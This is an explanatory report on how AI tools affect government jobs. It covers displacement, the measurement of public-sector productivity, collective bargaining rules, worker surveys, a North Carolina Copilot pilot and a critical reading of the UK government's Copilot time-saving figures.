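# AI and public-sector jobs: what has changed for government workers and how governments have responded

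## How AI can change a government job

City, state and national governments have begun to give their employees artificial intelligence (AI) tools, most often chat assistants built into existing office software. They hope the tools will make services faster or cheaper. Unions worry about jobs and about how little say their members have when employers introduce a new tool. A few governments have written laws or signed agreements to protect their staff. The evidence so far comes largely from surveys and short trials, most of which covered tools from 2024.

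Generative AI is easy to confuse with automated decision-making systems. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, produces text, images or code on request. A housing officer might have it draft a letter to a tenant, then correct the draft and sign it. An automated decision-making system makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as a benefit award or a dismissal. That person may be a claimant whose application the system scores for fraud risk, or an employee whose rating or contract depends on its output. In the Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 2656* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, the bill's author raises concerns about generative AI replacing jobs and about opaque algorithms biasing performance reviews, promotions and discipline. A generative AI product can also serve as a decision-making system, for example when a manager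 pastes staff records into a chatbot and follows its ranking.

### What sets a public employer apart

A government department usually cannot cut posts quickly and keep the money, as a private firm that needs fewer clerks often can. An elected body, such as a city council or a parliament, sets the department's budget, usually for a year or two at a time and often with a fixed number of posts. A manager who frees up staff time may therefore have no authority to spend the saving on something else. The elected body may also reduce the next budget by the amount saved, which gives the manager a reason not to publicize the saving.

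Civil service rules developed partly to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters. They typically require open competition for hiring and a stated cause for dismissal, and they often set the order of layoffs by seniority. As a result, the worker who is laid off may not be the one whose tasks an AI tool took over.

Many services also have to continue regardless of staffing. A city cannot stop answering emergency calls, and a benefits office must deal with every eligible claimant. Most users pay no fee, so services are rationed largely by queues instead of prices, and there is often a backlog that staff can work on when a tool saves them time.

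US government workers are far more likely than private-sector workers to belong to a union. In 2025, 32.9% of public employees were union members, as were 37.8% of those in local government, compared with 5.9% of private-sector workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

Governments rarely sell what they produce, so it is hard to tell whether an AI tool has helped. The Productivity Institute, a research organisation, gives the example of policing, which tends to make a whole community marginally safer. No single person receives that service, so there is no price to measure its value by.

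### What can happen to the job

Public debate tends to focus on layoffs, in which an employer dismisses people because it no longer needs their work. Layoffs are among the harder changes for a government to make. It is easier to shrink the workforce through attrition, by not replacing people who leave. A department can also leave existing vacancies unfilled or cut them from the budget. Nobody loses a job in that case, but applicants have fewer openings. Redeployment moves staff to other work, with or without retraining.

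Other changes do not affect the number of jobs. A caseworker who used to write up interviews may now check an AI's write-up, which can be duller or more demanding, depending on how good the AI is. Managers may also raise staff targets. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* that rising expectations from senior management can absorb the time a tool saves. Software that logs each call and document also makes closer monitoring easy. All of these changes can affect job quality, which covers workload, control, satisfaction, skill, monitoring and security.

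Displacement is the loss of a job, hours, pay or duties because a tool now does the work. The term covers much more than layoffs, and includes a typist who keeps her salary but loses half her duties. The cause can be hard to establish because governments cut posts for many reasons, such as falling tax revenue. If a department buys Copilot in the same year that it stops replacing departing staff, either the budget or the software could plausibly be the cause.

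### From minutes saved to posts

Suppose an office has 100 clerks who each work 450 minutes a day, and a chat assistant saves each of them 20 minutes a day. Together they save 2,000 minutes a day, which is the working time of about 4.4 full-time staff.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every clerk uses the tool every day and that the 20 minutes is what remains after checking and correcting. If only 60 clerks use it, and each spends 5 of the 20 minutes on corrections, the office frees 900 minutes a day, or two posts. The saved time is also spread across 100 clerks, so to cut posts, managers must move the leavers' cases to the clerks who stay. If all 100 clerks do save 20 minutes, four posts could go, because the work would take 43,000 minutes a day and 96 clerks supply 43,200. Cutting a fifth post would leave the office 250 minutes short each day.

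In many trials, time savings are self-reported: workers estimate how many minutes a tool saved them, as in the British government's trial of Copilot with 20,000 officials. Workers have to guess how long a letter would have taken without the tool, and may forget the time they spent correcting the draft.

Even an accurate figure for minutes would not be a figure for productivity, which is the amount and quality of service produced for a given amount of staff time and money. Minutes are an input. Whether the public gets more for its money depends on what the clerks and their managers do next. Say each case used to take 30 minutes, so that the office handled 1,500 a day. Its freed time could go in any of these directions:

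| Use of the time | Result in the office | What an evaluator would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| More cases | Up to about 1,570 cases a day, if enough are waiting | Completed cases of similar difficulty; size of the backlog |
| Better work | 1,500 cases, with more care on each | Errors, successful appeals, complaints |
| Slack | 1,500 cases and an easier day | Hours worked, including unpaid ones; workload; staff satisfaction |
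| Fewer posts | 1,500 cases with 96 clerks | Posts, vacancies and payroll; the price of the tool; errors |

Handling more cases raises productivity if the decisions are as good as before. Better work raises it too, but evaluators have to assess quality to see this, because a count of cases can't distinguish better work from slack. Slack doesn't raise productivity, and slightly lowers it once the cost of the software is included, though it may help tired staff, who may then stay longer. Cutting posts raises productivity if the remaining 96 workers keep up the standard, which should be checked some months after the cuts.

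Real offices will do some of each, so an evaluator needs most of the data in the right-hand column, from both before and after the tool arrived. A comparison group of similar staff without the tool matters just as much, because its results show what would have happened anyway. If the clerks' output rises by 5% after they get the assistant, and output at a similar office without it rises by 4% over the same months because the claim form became simpler, the assistant accounts for about one percentage point of the increase.

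### How official statistics measure public services

National statisticians face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a competitive market, a product's price reflects both what it costs to make and what buyers think it is worth, but most public services have no price. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) describes two substitutes. One is to value output at the cost of its inputs, but then output divided by input is always one, so measured productivity cannot change whatever the staff do. The better method is to count what the service delivers, such as hospital operations, and adjust the count for quality. To show why the adjustment is needed, the review gives the example of a factory that goes from making one good brick to making two broken ones, which does not double its output.

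Britain's statistics agency, the Office for National Statistics, measures public services by counting their output where it has the data. For much of police work, it counts closed cases and weights them by the police time that each type of offence and outcome requires, so a case that ends in a charge adds more than one with no suspect. For tax collection, it counts taxpayers and measures quality by the tax gap, the difference between the tax due and the tax collected.

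Adjusting output for quality can turn a rise into a fall. In 2023 the volume of work in courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose by 2.9%, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) recorded a 4.7% fall in output after accounting for worse court delays, reoffending and prison safety. In the same year, productivity in the running of social security rose by 10.6%, mostly because inputs fell by 7.4%. The ONS thought inputs had probably fallen because fewer temporary staff were kept on.

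Direct counts covered 61.9% of public-service output in that year. For the rest, including defence, immigration, housing, environmental protection and general public services, the agency assumes zero productivity growth, so the national figures would not show productivity gains from AI in these services. If a council housing department did the same work with four fewer clerks, the statistics would record a fall in output to match the fall in staff, and no productivity gain.

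Using these methods, the Office for National Statistics estimated in November 2023 that UK public-service productivity had grown by an average of 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019. It kept that figure in March 2025 after overhauling its methods. Productivity declined slightly up to 2010 and rose steadily afterwards. Total growth over the 22 years was roughly 4.5%. The imaginary clerks would raise their output by about as much at once if they spent all of their 20 minutes on extra cases. This comparison overstates the tool's effect, because the official measure divides output by all inputs, including buildings and purchased goods, and not by staff time alone. It still helps explain why finance ministries are interested in saving 20 minutes a day, but it is also a reason to doubt that all the saved time becomes extra services.

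In its latest release, from November 2026, the Office for National Statistics estimates that productivity grew 0.3% in the year to June 2026, with output up 2.0% and inputs up 1.6%. Its provisional estimate of growth for 2025 is 0.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% a year in the decade before the pandemic, which leaves productivity 2.9% below its 2019 level. Later revisions could change the 2025 figure substantially, as its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 2.9%. An AI effect of a few tenths of a percent would be too small to detect within that range. The agency has also not adjusted for changes in quality since 2023, so the figures would not reflect clearer letters or fewer mistakes since then. For now, evidence about AI has to come from studies of particular tools and workplaces.

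### Bargaining over new tools

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union over pay, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board's *Are You Covered?* confirms that the main US federal law on the subject, the National Labor Relations Act, excludes government employees. Each state sets its own rules for its state and local workers, who generally have no bargaining rights unless a statute grants them, according to the Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement. *States that ban or limit collective bargaining rights...*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, lists North and South Carolina as banning bargaining over pay for all public workers, and New York, California and Pennsylvania as requiring it for all; Texas requires it for police and firefighters and bans it for teachers. Union membership among full-time state and local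 staff ranged from 6.3% in South Carolina to 77.8% in Connecticut in data for 2020 to 2024.

The rules can also change fast. Utah banned public-sector bargaining early in 2025 and lifted the ban that December (Education Week, 2025, *Utah Repeals Ban on Collective Bargaining for Teachers and Other Workers*). In May 2026, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that would have extended bargaining rights to about 500,000 public employees, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so bargaining there still depends on whether a locality opts in. Separate rules apply to federal employees, and a presidential order has banned bargaining at most federal agencies on national security grounds. Unions are contesting the ban at the Defense Department (Wagner, 2026, *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*). At the end of November 2026, the Bureau of Prisons was appealing rulings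 that had stopped it from ending its union contracts (Wagner, 2026, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*).

Where a union does have bargaining rights, state law also determines which decisions about a new tool the employer must negotiate and which it may make alone. A union that learns of a tool only after the employer has signed the vendor contract has little left to negotiate. This is the argument for advance notice, a duty to tell a union or staff a set number of days before the employer buys or uses an AI tool. The California bill proposed 45 days. Employer and union can also add a side letter, a binding agreement, to their main contract. A side letter lets them settle terms for AI without reopening the rest of the contract, which is useful because main contracts often run for several years and chat assistants change every few months.

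## What 3,362 public workers in ten countries say about AI at work

Many public employees started using AI before their employers had chosen a tool or their unions had anything to negotiate. Esnaashari and colleagues, most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025 and published the results 20 months later, in November 2026. Newer surveys give better figures for how many government workers use AI, but cover its effects on their jobs in less detail.

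### Who answered

The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for money, and paid each about £1.20 for roughly seven minutes. There were 999 respondents from the UK, 950 from the US and 845 from South Africa. The other 568 came from seven EU countries, with between 59 and 91 from each, too few to say much about any one country.

People who take paid surveys online are probably more at ease with new software than the average nurse or clerk, so the figures for AI use are likely too high. The questionnaire was only in English, so public workers in countries such as Poland and Spain who read little English could not take it. Those who do read English are probably younger than their colleagues. Among the EU respondents, 41% were under 30, compared with 12% of the British ones.

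Pollsters usually correct for such imbalances by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Esnaashari and colleagues did not, so their overall averages depend on how many people answered in each place. A quarter of the sample is South African, and South Africans reported the most AI use. Without them, the share of respondents who have used generative AI would drop from 68% to about 63%.

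The lack of weighting also affects comparisons between regions, since more than half of the South African respondents were under 30. But age explains only a little of South Africa's lead. If people of each age had used generative AI at the survey's average rate for that age, the South African sample would be about six percentage points ahead of the British one, compared with the actual gap of 29 points. The South African sample also had more supervisors and technology staff, who use AI more than others do, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference between public workers in the two countries.

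### How many use AI, and how many employers provide it

In every region, far more respondents had used generative AI at work than said their organisation had adopted AI:

| Region | Respondents under 30 | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 52% | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 19% | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 41% | 65% | 19% |
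| United Kingdom | 12% | 55% | 36% |

The gap is widest in the EU, at 46 points. Among EU education workers, 86% had used AI of some kind and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. Some of the gap may exist because staff don't know what their organisation has adopted. A teacher, for example, may be unaware of a licence that the head office bought. The figures for use also seem to include people who have stopped using AI. Of all respondents, 63% currently used AI of some kind and another 11% had stopped.

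More recent American figures are much lower. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of US public employees polled by Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. Only 21% used it several times a week or more. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once counts as a user in the Prolific survey but perhaps not in Gallup's. Still, Gallup found far fewer users even though it asked about nine months later, which suggests that Prolific attracted keen AI users. Gallup's 43% is the better current estimate for American government. The share has probably risen since, as 53% of all US employees used AI at least a few times a year by August 2026.

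The newest international figure comes from the research company Public First. Its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries and found that 74% use AI. Public First surveyed about 300 people per country in November and December 2025, using translated questionnaires, according to its *Methodology*. Esnaashari and colleagues also found 74% for AI of any kind, but the match does not mean that use stayed the same. Only five countries appear in both surveys, and Public First's others include India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, where governments have promoted AI heavily. Public First also relied on people who opt in to paid surveys, and Google, which sells AI tools to governments, sponsored the work.

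### Tools that the employer did not choose

A worker with a web browser can open ChatGPT without waiting for anyone to buy it. Esnaashari and colleagues call this bottom-up adoption and think it explains why use has run so far ahead of employers' plans. Australian public servants seem to have started the same way. A union survey reported in IDM's *From the Border to the Sea, Govt. AI Uptake Revealed* found that only 12% used AI tools themselves, mostly on their own initiative.

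The most obvious risk is to privacy. An employer that buys a tool can specify in the contract where the vendor stores data and whether it may train models on them, but a personal account comes with the vendor's consumer terms. If a housing officer pastes a tenant's letter into a personal account, the tenant's details leave the council's systems, and the council may have no way to find or delete them. More than 70% of respondents in the ten-country survey worried about the security and privacy of AI systems, and the share was highest in the EU, at 81%.

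Training suffers too, because employers can't easily teach staff to use tools they haven't provided. More than half of all respondents, and 65% of those in the UK, said there was not enough guidance. The British government had published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, but 14 months later only 8% of British respondents knew of it. Since 9% of the Americans also claimed to know of it, some respondents evidently ticked titles they had never read, and even the 8% may be too high. In October 2025 the UK Civil Service launched a training programme for all civil servants. Its *One Big Thing* (2025) reported that 28% felt confident using AI at work.

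Managers may not know who is using which AI tools. Public First found that, among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI without their manager knowing. These users are the most likely to work around the rules, so the figures are a poor guide to public servants in general. In a Deloitte survey of UK workers from all sectors, almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

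A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a report can't check it for the mistakes chatbots tend to make, or judge how long the next report should take. Hidden use can also mislead researchers who compare staff with and without a Copilot licence. Both groups may include people who use ChatGPT on their phones, which would make the licence look less useful than it is.

### Mostly emails and documents

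Respondents used generative AI mainly for office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read and edit documents or to write and review reports. In every profession, they used it least for work directly with members of the public. The typical use is fairly easy to check, because workers can read an email before sending it, but a summary of a long document is easy to check only for someone who has read the original.

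Use of generative AI varied widely by profession. In technology and digital services, 88% of respondents had used it, as had 79% in education and 64% in healthcare. The lowest shares were 53% in public safety and 49% in social welfare and housing. Writing up meeting minutes was a common use in that last field. Respondents there were also among the most worried about bias, which nearly 70% saw as a serious concern, compared with about half in technology. Their caution is understandable, because a biased summary can do more damage when it describes a family's circumstances than when it describes software.

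In the UK, use has grown quickly. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% of 938 British workers surveyed through Prolific in November 2023 used generative AI, compared with 55% in the 2025 survey. The two figures are not quite comparable because the 55% includes former users, while the 2023 survey counted only current users and covered only the health service, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. If former users make up the same share of the 55% as they do for AI of all kinds, about 47% of the British respondents were current users in 2025, still more than double the 2023 figure.

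Workers also use a wider range of tools than before. In 2023, 63% of users named ChatGPT and 5% named the next most popular system, Google's Bard. By 2025 ChatGPT still led, but Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, Bard's successor, had become common.

### Productivity and rising expectations

About 80% of users in the ten-country survey said generative AI had made them more productive, and 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. These are opinions, and they may skew positive because people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, although the researchers also asked former users. Among supervisors, 85% reported a gain in productivity, compared with 75% of other staff.

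In 2023, health service staff told Bright and colleagues that they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and that AI, used well, could cut this to less than 30%, saving a full day each week. The researchers suggested that such a saving could support a four-day week. British civil servants have since reported much smaller savings, though they do different work from nurses and their estimates are as rough as those in the British trial of Copilot. In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which 343,961 civil servants answered, 27% of staff at the median of 102 organisations said AI saved them an hour or more a week. The figure ranged from 57% at the science and technology department to 6.5% at the Scottish courts service, according to Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*.

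In the ten-country survey, 29% of users said generative AI had increased what was expected of them at work. Esnaashari and colleagues see this as a possible sign that higher demands are absorbing the time saved, but they can't show this with a single survey that didn't track hours or caseloads. Workers can also face higher expectations and still have time left over, for example if the tool saves an hour and their manager fills only half of it with extra work.

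More than half of the users who said that expectations had risen were South African, although South Africans made up under a third of all users. More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. By March 2025, users in those three regions typically felt more productive and reported no increase in demands.

That could change as employers follow their staff in adopting AI. Managers have no reason to raise targets because of a tool they don't know about, and expectations had risen most where employers had adopted AI. South Africa had the highest adoption rate of the four regions, and technology and digital services had the highest of the professions, at 66%. Nearly half of the AI users in that profession said more was expected of them. This evidence is suggestive but weak, partly because about half of the technology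 staff in the sample were South African, so the two patterns involve many of the same people.

Few respondents, about 18%, were concerned about job security (16% of AI users and 23% of non-users). In the 2023 British survey, 16% worried that AI would eventually replace them. Many more people expect AI to change how they do their current job. In the median civil service organisation, 76% thought this was likely within five years.

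The lower figure for users might mean that experience with AI reassures people, or that people who already feel secure are more willing to try it. Researchers would have to follow the same workers over time to tell these explanations apart.

### Before and after a pilot in North Carolina

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports on a trial at North Carolina's Department of Transportation, where Mohamadi Hezaveh works. In 2025 the department gave about 175 of its roughly 11,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot for eight weeks, with weekly training. All of them answered a questionnaire before they had access, and 133 answered again in the last week. The researchers dropped nine who gave the same answer to every question in either round, which left 124. The questionnaire had four questions on each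 of four topics: how useful Copilot was, how easy it was to use, whether the person intended to use it and how far they trusted it. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average score for usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62. The other three scores rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Before the pilot, when staff gave their first ratings, 81% had little or no experience of Copilot. Use fell furthest short of expectations for charts and presentations. About 73% had expected to use Copilot for data and charts, but only 43% did. For presentations, 62% had expected to use it and 34% did. But 92% used it for summaries, slightly more than had planned to. Staff seem to have found a narrower use for the tool than they had hoped, but they still meant to keep using it.

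Opinions also moved towards the middle. Of the 19 most enthusiastic employees, whom the researchers called Champions, 13 ended up in a less enthusiastic group, while 14 of the 35 Skeptics became more positive. Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time (regression to the mean). That effect does not explain the fall in the average usefulness score.

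Worries about accuracy fell from about three-quarters of the staff to 44%, and worries about privacy and data fell from 56% to 23%. Concern about jobs and skills rose from 18% to 44%. This counts against the idea that using AI reassures people about their work, and makes it more likely that the calmer users in the ten-country survey were already calmer before they used it. But the jobs and skills category also includes fears of relying too much on AI and of losing the habit of critical thinking, so the 44% can't all be people who expect to lose their jobs. Shoghli and colleagues also had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from news about AI during the eight weeks rather than from using Copilot.

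## The British trial of Copilot with 20,000 officials

The North Carolina pilot collected the opinions of about 175 people. A British trial of the same software involved 20,000 officials. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and ministers were still quoting that figure a year later to argue for AI in government. One department in the trial kept more detailed records, which give a better idea of what the 26 minutes is worth.

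### How officials arrived at 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service, which leads the British government's work on technology, ran the trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations took part, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government. Staff received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a version of the assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and can search the documents its user has permission to open.

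Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, the Government Digital Service reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). They chose from bands running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts counted each band as its midpoint, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. This gave an average saving of 26 minutes a day. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour, while 17% noticed no clear saving. Most (82%) said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

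Capping the top band at 60 minutes probably made the average a little too low. A bigger problem is that the respondents were mostly keen users. Only about 36% of the 20,000 officials responded, and of those, 82% used Copilot several times a week or more and just 2% had never used it. Among the 14,500 people for whom the Government Digital Service had usage data, about a fifth had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days. People who liked the tool also had a reason to give generous estimates, since they might have lost their licences if the results were poor.

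Users reported saving the most time on drafting documents (24 minutes), followed by presentations (19 minutes) and communication tasks such as scheduling meetings (9 minutes). Professions and departments that knew AI tools well reported bigger savings. This may mean that practice helps, and the Government Digital Service recommended training based on this finding, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may also give higher estimates.

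### The claim of 1,130 full-time staff

The government published the results on 2 June 2025 with a press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. According to the release, the saving was the "equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back", every year. The release didn't include the calculation. If 20,000 people each save 26 minutes a day, they save 520,000 minutes in total, which matches the figure if a working day is 7 hours 40 minutes. The annual saving of 13 days per person also matches, since 20,000 people would save 260,000 days, the same as 1,130 people working 230 days each.

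A standard civil service week is 37 hours, or 7 hours 24 minutes a day. On that basis, the time saved would be the equivalent of 1,171 full-time staff rather than 1,130. The total depends far more on the assumption that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as the 7,115 who answered the survey. If a fifth of licence holders saved nothing and the rest saved 26 minutes a day, the total falls to about 900. If only the people who answered the survey saved any time, it falls to about 400. The true figure is probably between 400 and 1,130, if respondents estimated their own savings correctly.

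Many officials each saved a small amount of time, and the Government Digital Service could not establish what they did with it. Users said they spent more time on strategic work.

### One department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences and ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and about 30% to staff picked at random, spread across grades and parts of the department. The random selection was a good idea because volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic than the average official.

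The evaluators then asked licence holders to keep a one-week diary, usually in November 2024, of each task they used Copilot for. They received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of these. About a third of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with fewer than one in five of the people picked at random, which undid some of the benefit of the random selection. The evaluators did not weight the answers, partly because the two groups were about equally satisfied with Copilot. But only about 54 of the people picked at random had replied, too few to rule out a moderate difference in satisfaction, and the evaluators did not test whether the two groups saved different amounts of time.

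For each task, officials wrote down how long it had taken with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. They also said whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The basic calculation is:

time saved = estimated time without Copilot − time taken with Copilot

The evaluators changed it in two cases. If an official did not use the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, they counted all the time spent with Copilot as a loss. Three invented tasks show the effect:

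| Task | Estimated time without Copilot | Time with Copilot | Basic saving | Saving as counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a briefing and send it | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Make slides, then throw them away | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours | −0.5 hours |
| Summarise a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up | 1 hour | 0.25 hours | 0.75 hours | −0.25 hours |
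| Total | 6 hours | 2.25 hours | 3.75 hours | 0.75 hours |

The official who threw the slides away still has to make them by hand. That takes the usual two hours, so the half hour spent with Copilot is added time. The meeting summary is also extra work, and it would make no sense to count it as saving 45 minutes. But it may help a colleague who missed the meeting. Under the rule, it counts for nothing, which is reasonable when measuring hours but could hide an improvement in the service.

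### Which tasks gained and which lost

Writing tasks came out best, and a few others took longer with Copilot than without. The table gives the average saving per task for the main types:

| Task | Times recorded | Basic saving (hours) | Saving as counted (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports or briefings | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
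| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

Images are the clearest case for the adjustment, because officials made them faster with Copilot but often didn't use them or hadn't needed them. The figures for images and scheduling come from very few tasks, so they are only rough estimates.

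Multiplying the average time saved on each of the 16 types of task by the number of tasks of that type, then adding the results, gives about 610 hours saved in the week by the 300 people who kept diaries. That is roughly 24 minutes per person per working day, close to the 26 minutes in the wider trial. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the wider trial did not make the two adjustments applied to the diaries. Without those adjustments, the diaries would give more than twice as much time saved. The department also warned against comparing its results with those of other evaluations, because their aims and methods differed.

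Usage data from Microsoft cast further doubt on whether the average licence holder saved 26 minutes a day. Users in the department took an average of 72 actions with Copilot over the 63 working days of the pilot, or about 1.14 a day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes. A good first draft of a briefing might save that much time, but an email would not. About 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day.

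### Eleven people with a stopwatch

The evaluators knew that diaries could be biased, so they also watched people work. In 11 sessions in February and March 2025, six people with Copilot and five without did short fictional tasks while sharing their screens. In half of the sessions, people analysed a dataset and presented the results on a slide, and in the others they compared two reports and wrote a short email about them. A second researcher marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

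| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summary of two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

Each figure here comes from at most three people, so one slow reader or one Excel expert could have produced any of the differences. Still, it is plausible that Copilot helped a lot with summaries, made almost no difference to emails, and did badly with numbers. Speed alone is a poor measure, because people with Copilot finished the slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but someone would have had to correct it.

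The department concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, so bias had little effect on the reported savings. That conclusion is too generous, because the sessions and the diaries disagreed on two of the four tasks. For data analysis, diary writers reported large savings, but the observed users were slower and less accurate than people without Copilot. Too few people were observed to prove the diary writers wrong, but the result gives no reason to be confident in their reports.

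Mistakes also turned up in ordinary use. Of the diary writers, 22% said Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said it never had. The rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. The true share is probably higher than 22%, since people can report only the errors they notice. Most users said they checked the output, but some admitted checking less thoroughly when they did not plan to share it. Checking took longer than usual for 30% of the presentations and less time than usual for about half of the emails.

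### What "no evidence" of higher productivity means

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Six staff without licences, five in a focus group and one by email, had not noticed their colleagues getting more done. These findings do not show that Copilot does not work.

The study could not have detected a rise in productivity. If every licence holder had used 24 minutes a day to write extra briefings of the same quality, they would have done about 5% more work. The evaluators would have missed the increase because they had not counted briefings before the pilot or in a comparison group. People in the focus group would hardly have noticed either, because few officials know how many briefings their colleagues write in a week. The department acknowledged that productivity was "not a key aim" and that it had collected little data on it.

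A study is evidence of no effect only if it would probably have detected an effect of a realistic size. To do so, it needs a measure of output, a comparison group and enough people. This study had no measure of output, so its result is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss. Ministers also had no measure of output when they described the 26 minutes as a boost to productivity, which undermines their claim.

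In interviews, some officials said they used the time they saved for work they considered more valuable, such as policy thinking. Others said they went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

The evidence on job quality is a little better, though the department had no comparison group for this either. Sixty percent of diary writers said Copilot had made them more satisfied at work, and hardly anyone said it had made them less satisfied. Neurodiverse staff, such as those with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, were more likely than others to be satisfied and to recommend the tool. Those differences are statistically weak, and the evaluators ran many tests, but the interviews are consistent with them. One official with a hearing disability said they could relax in meetings, and even take a sip of water, without worrying about missing something. Legal and policy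 staff, who need every word to be right, found Copilot less useful.

### Coding assistants

From November 2024 to February 2025, the Government Digital Service ran a parallel trial of AI coding assistants for programmers, mainly GitHub Copilot but also Google's Gemini Code Assist. The assistants suggested code as a programmer typed and answered questions about it. *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports an average saving of 56 minutes a working day, more than double the figure for office staff. A press release, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, gives the annual equivalent.

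This figure is also self-reported, and comes from only 424 survey answers. Users chose a number between 0 and 120 minutes, while the scale for office staff stopped at an hour. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that users might have been too optimistic and that savings on different tasks might overlap.

Records from GitHub Copilot show that programmers accepted 15.8% of the lines it suggested. The 56-minute figure could still be right, because an assistant can also save time by explaining old code or replacing a web search, and two-thirds of users said they spent less time searching. But the acceptance rate suggests that the saving didn't come mainly from the software writing their code for them. Programmers were also less attached to their tool than office staff were, with 58% saying they would not want to go back to working without it. Assistants have since changed more in programming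 than in most office work, so these results are a weak guide to what government programmers could save in late 2026.

### How far to trust workers' estimates

All of these averages rest on workers' guesses. The Australian Government, which also relied on workers' own assessments in its Copilot trial with nearly 5,765 licences, warned that they might understate the benefit as well as overstate it. For example, someone might not notice a two-minute saving that comes up 15 times a day.

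Small changes in method can also change the estimated time saving considerably. The Department for Work and Pensions took part in the same trial, but its own study, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, compared licence holders with other staff and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. State employees in Pennsylvania estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes a day. Some of this range must reflect real differences between tools and jobs, but nobody can tell how much, because the studies asked different people different questions.

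Comparing the estimates with records of working time would at least show whether tasks now take less time, but in Britain those records often don't exist. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Government services* (2025), was surprised to learn that the civil service had no standard policy on tracking staff time, and that departments whose systems could record it did not have to use them.

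### The £45 billion target

The British government hopes that digital technology, including AI, will eventually bring savings and productivity gains of £45 billion a year across the public sector. The figure comes from its January 2025 plan for digital government, which predates the trial's results. Simplifying and automating services was to bring £36 billion, moving them to cheaper online channels £4 billion, and reducing fraud and error £6 billion. These amounts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

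Ministers used the trial to make this target look achievable. The press release that announced the 26-minute figure presented it alongside the £45 billion. In a statement the same day, ministers called the trial's methodology "robust" and linked the findings to the January plan (*AI in Government*, UK Parliament, 2025). In an answer in December 2025, a minister was still citing the 26- and 56-minute figures as early evidence of AI's impact (*Public Sector*, Parallel Parliament).

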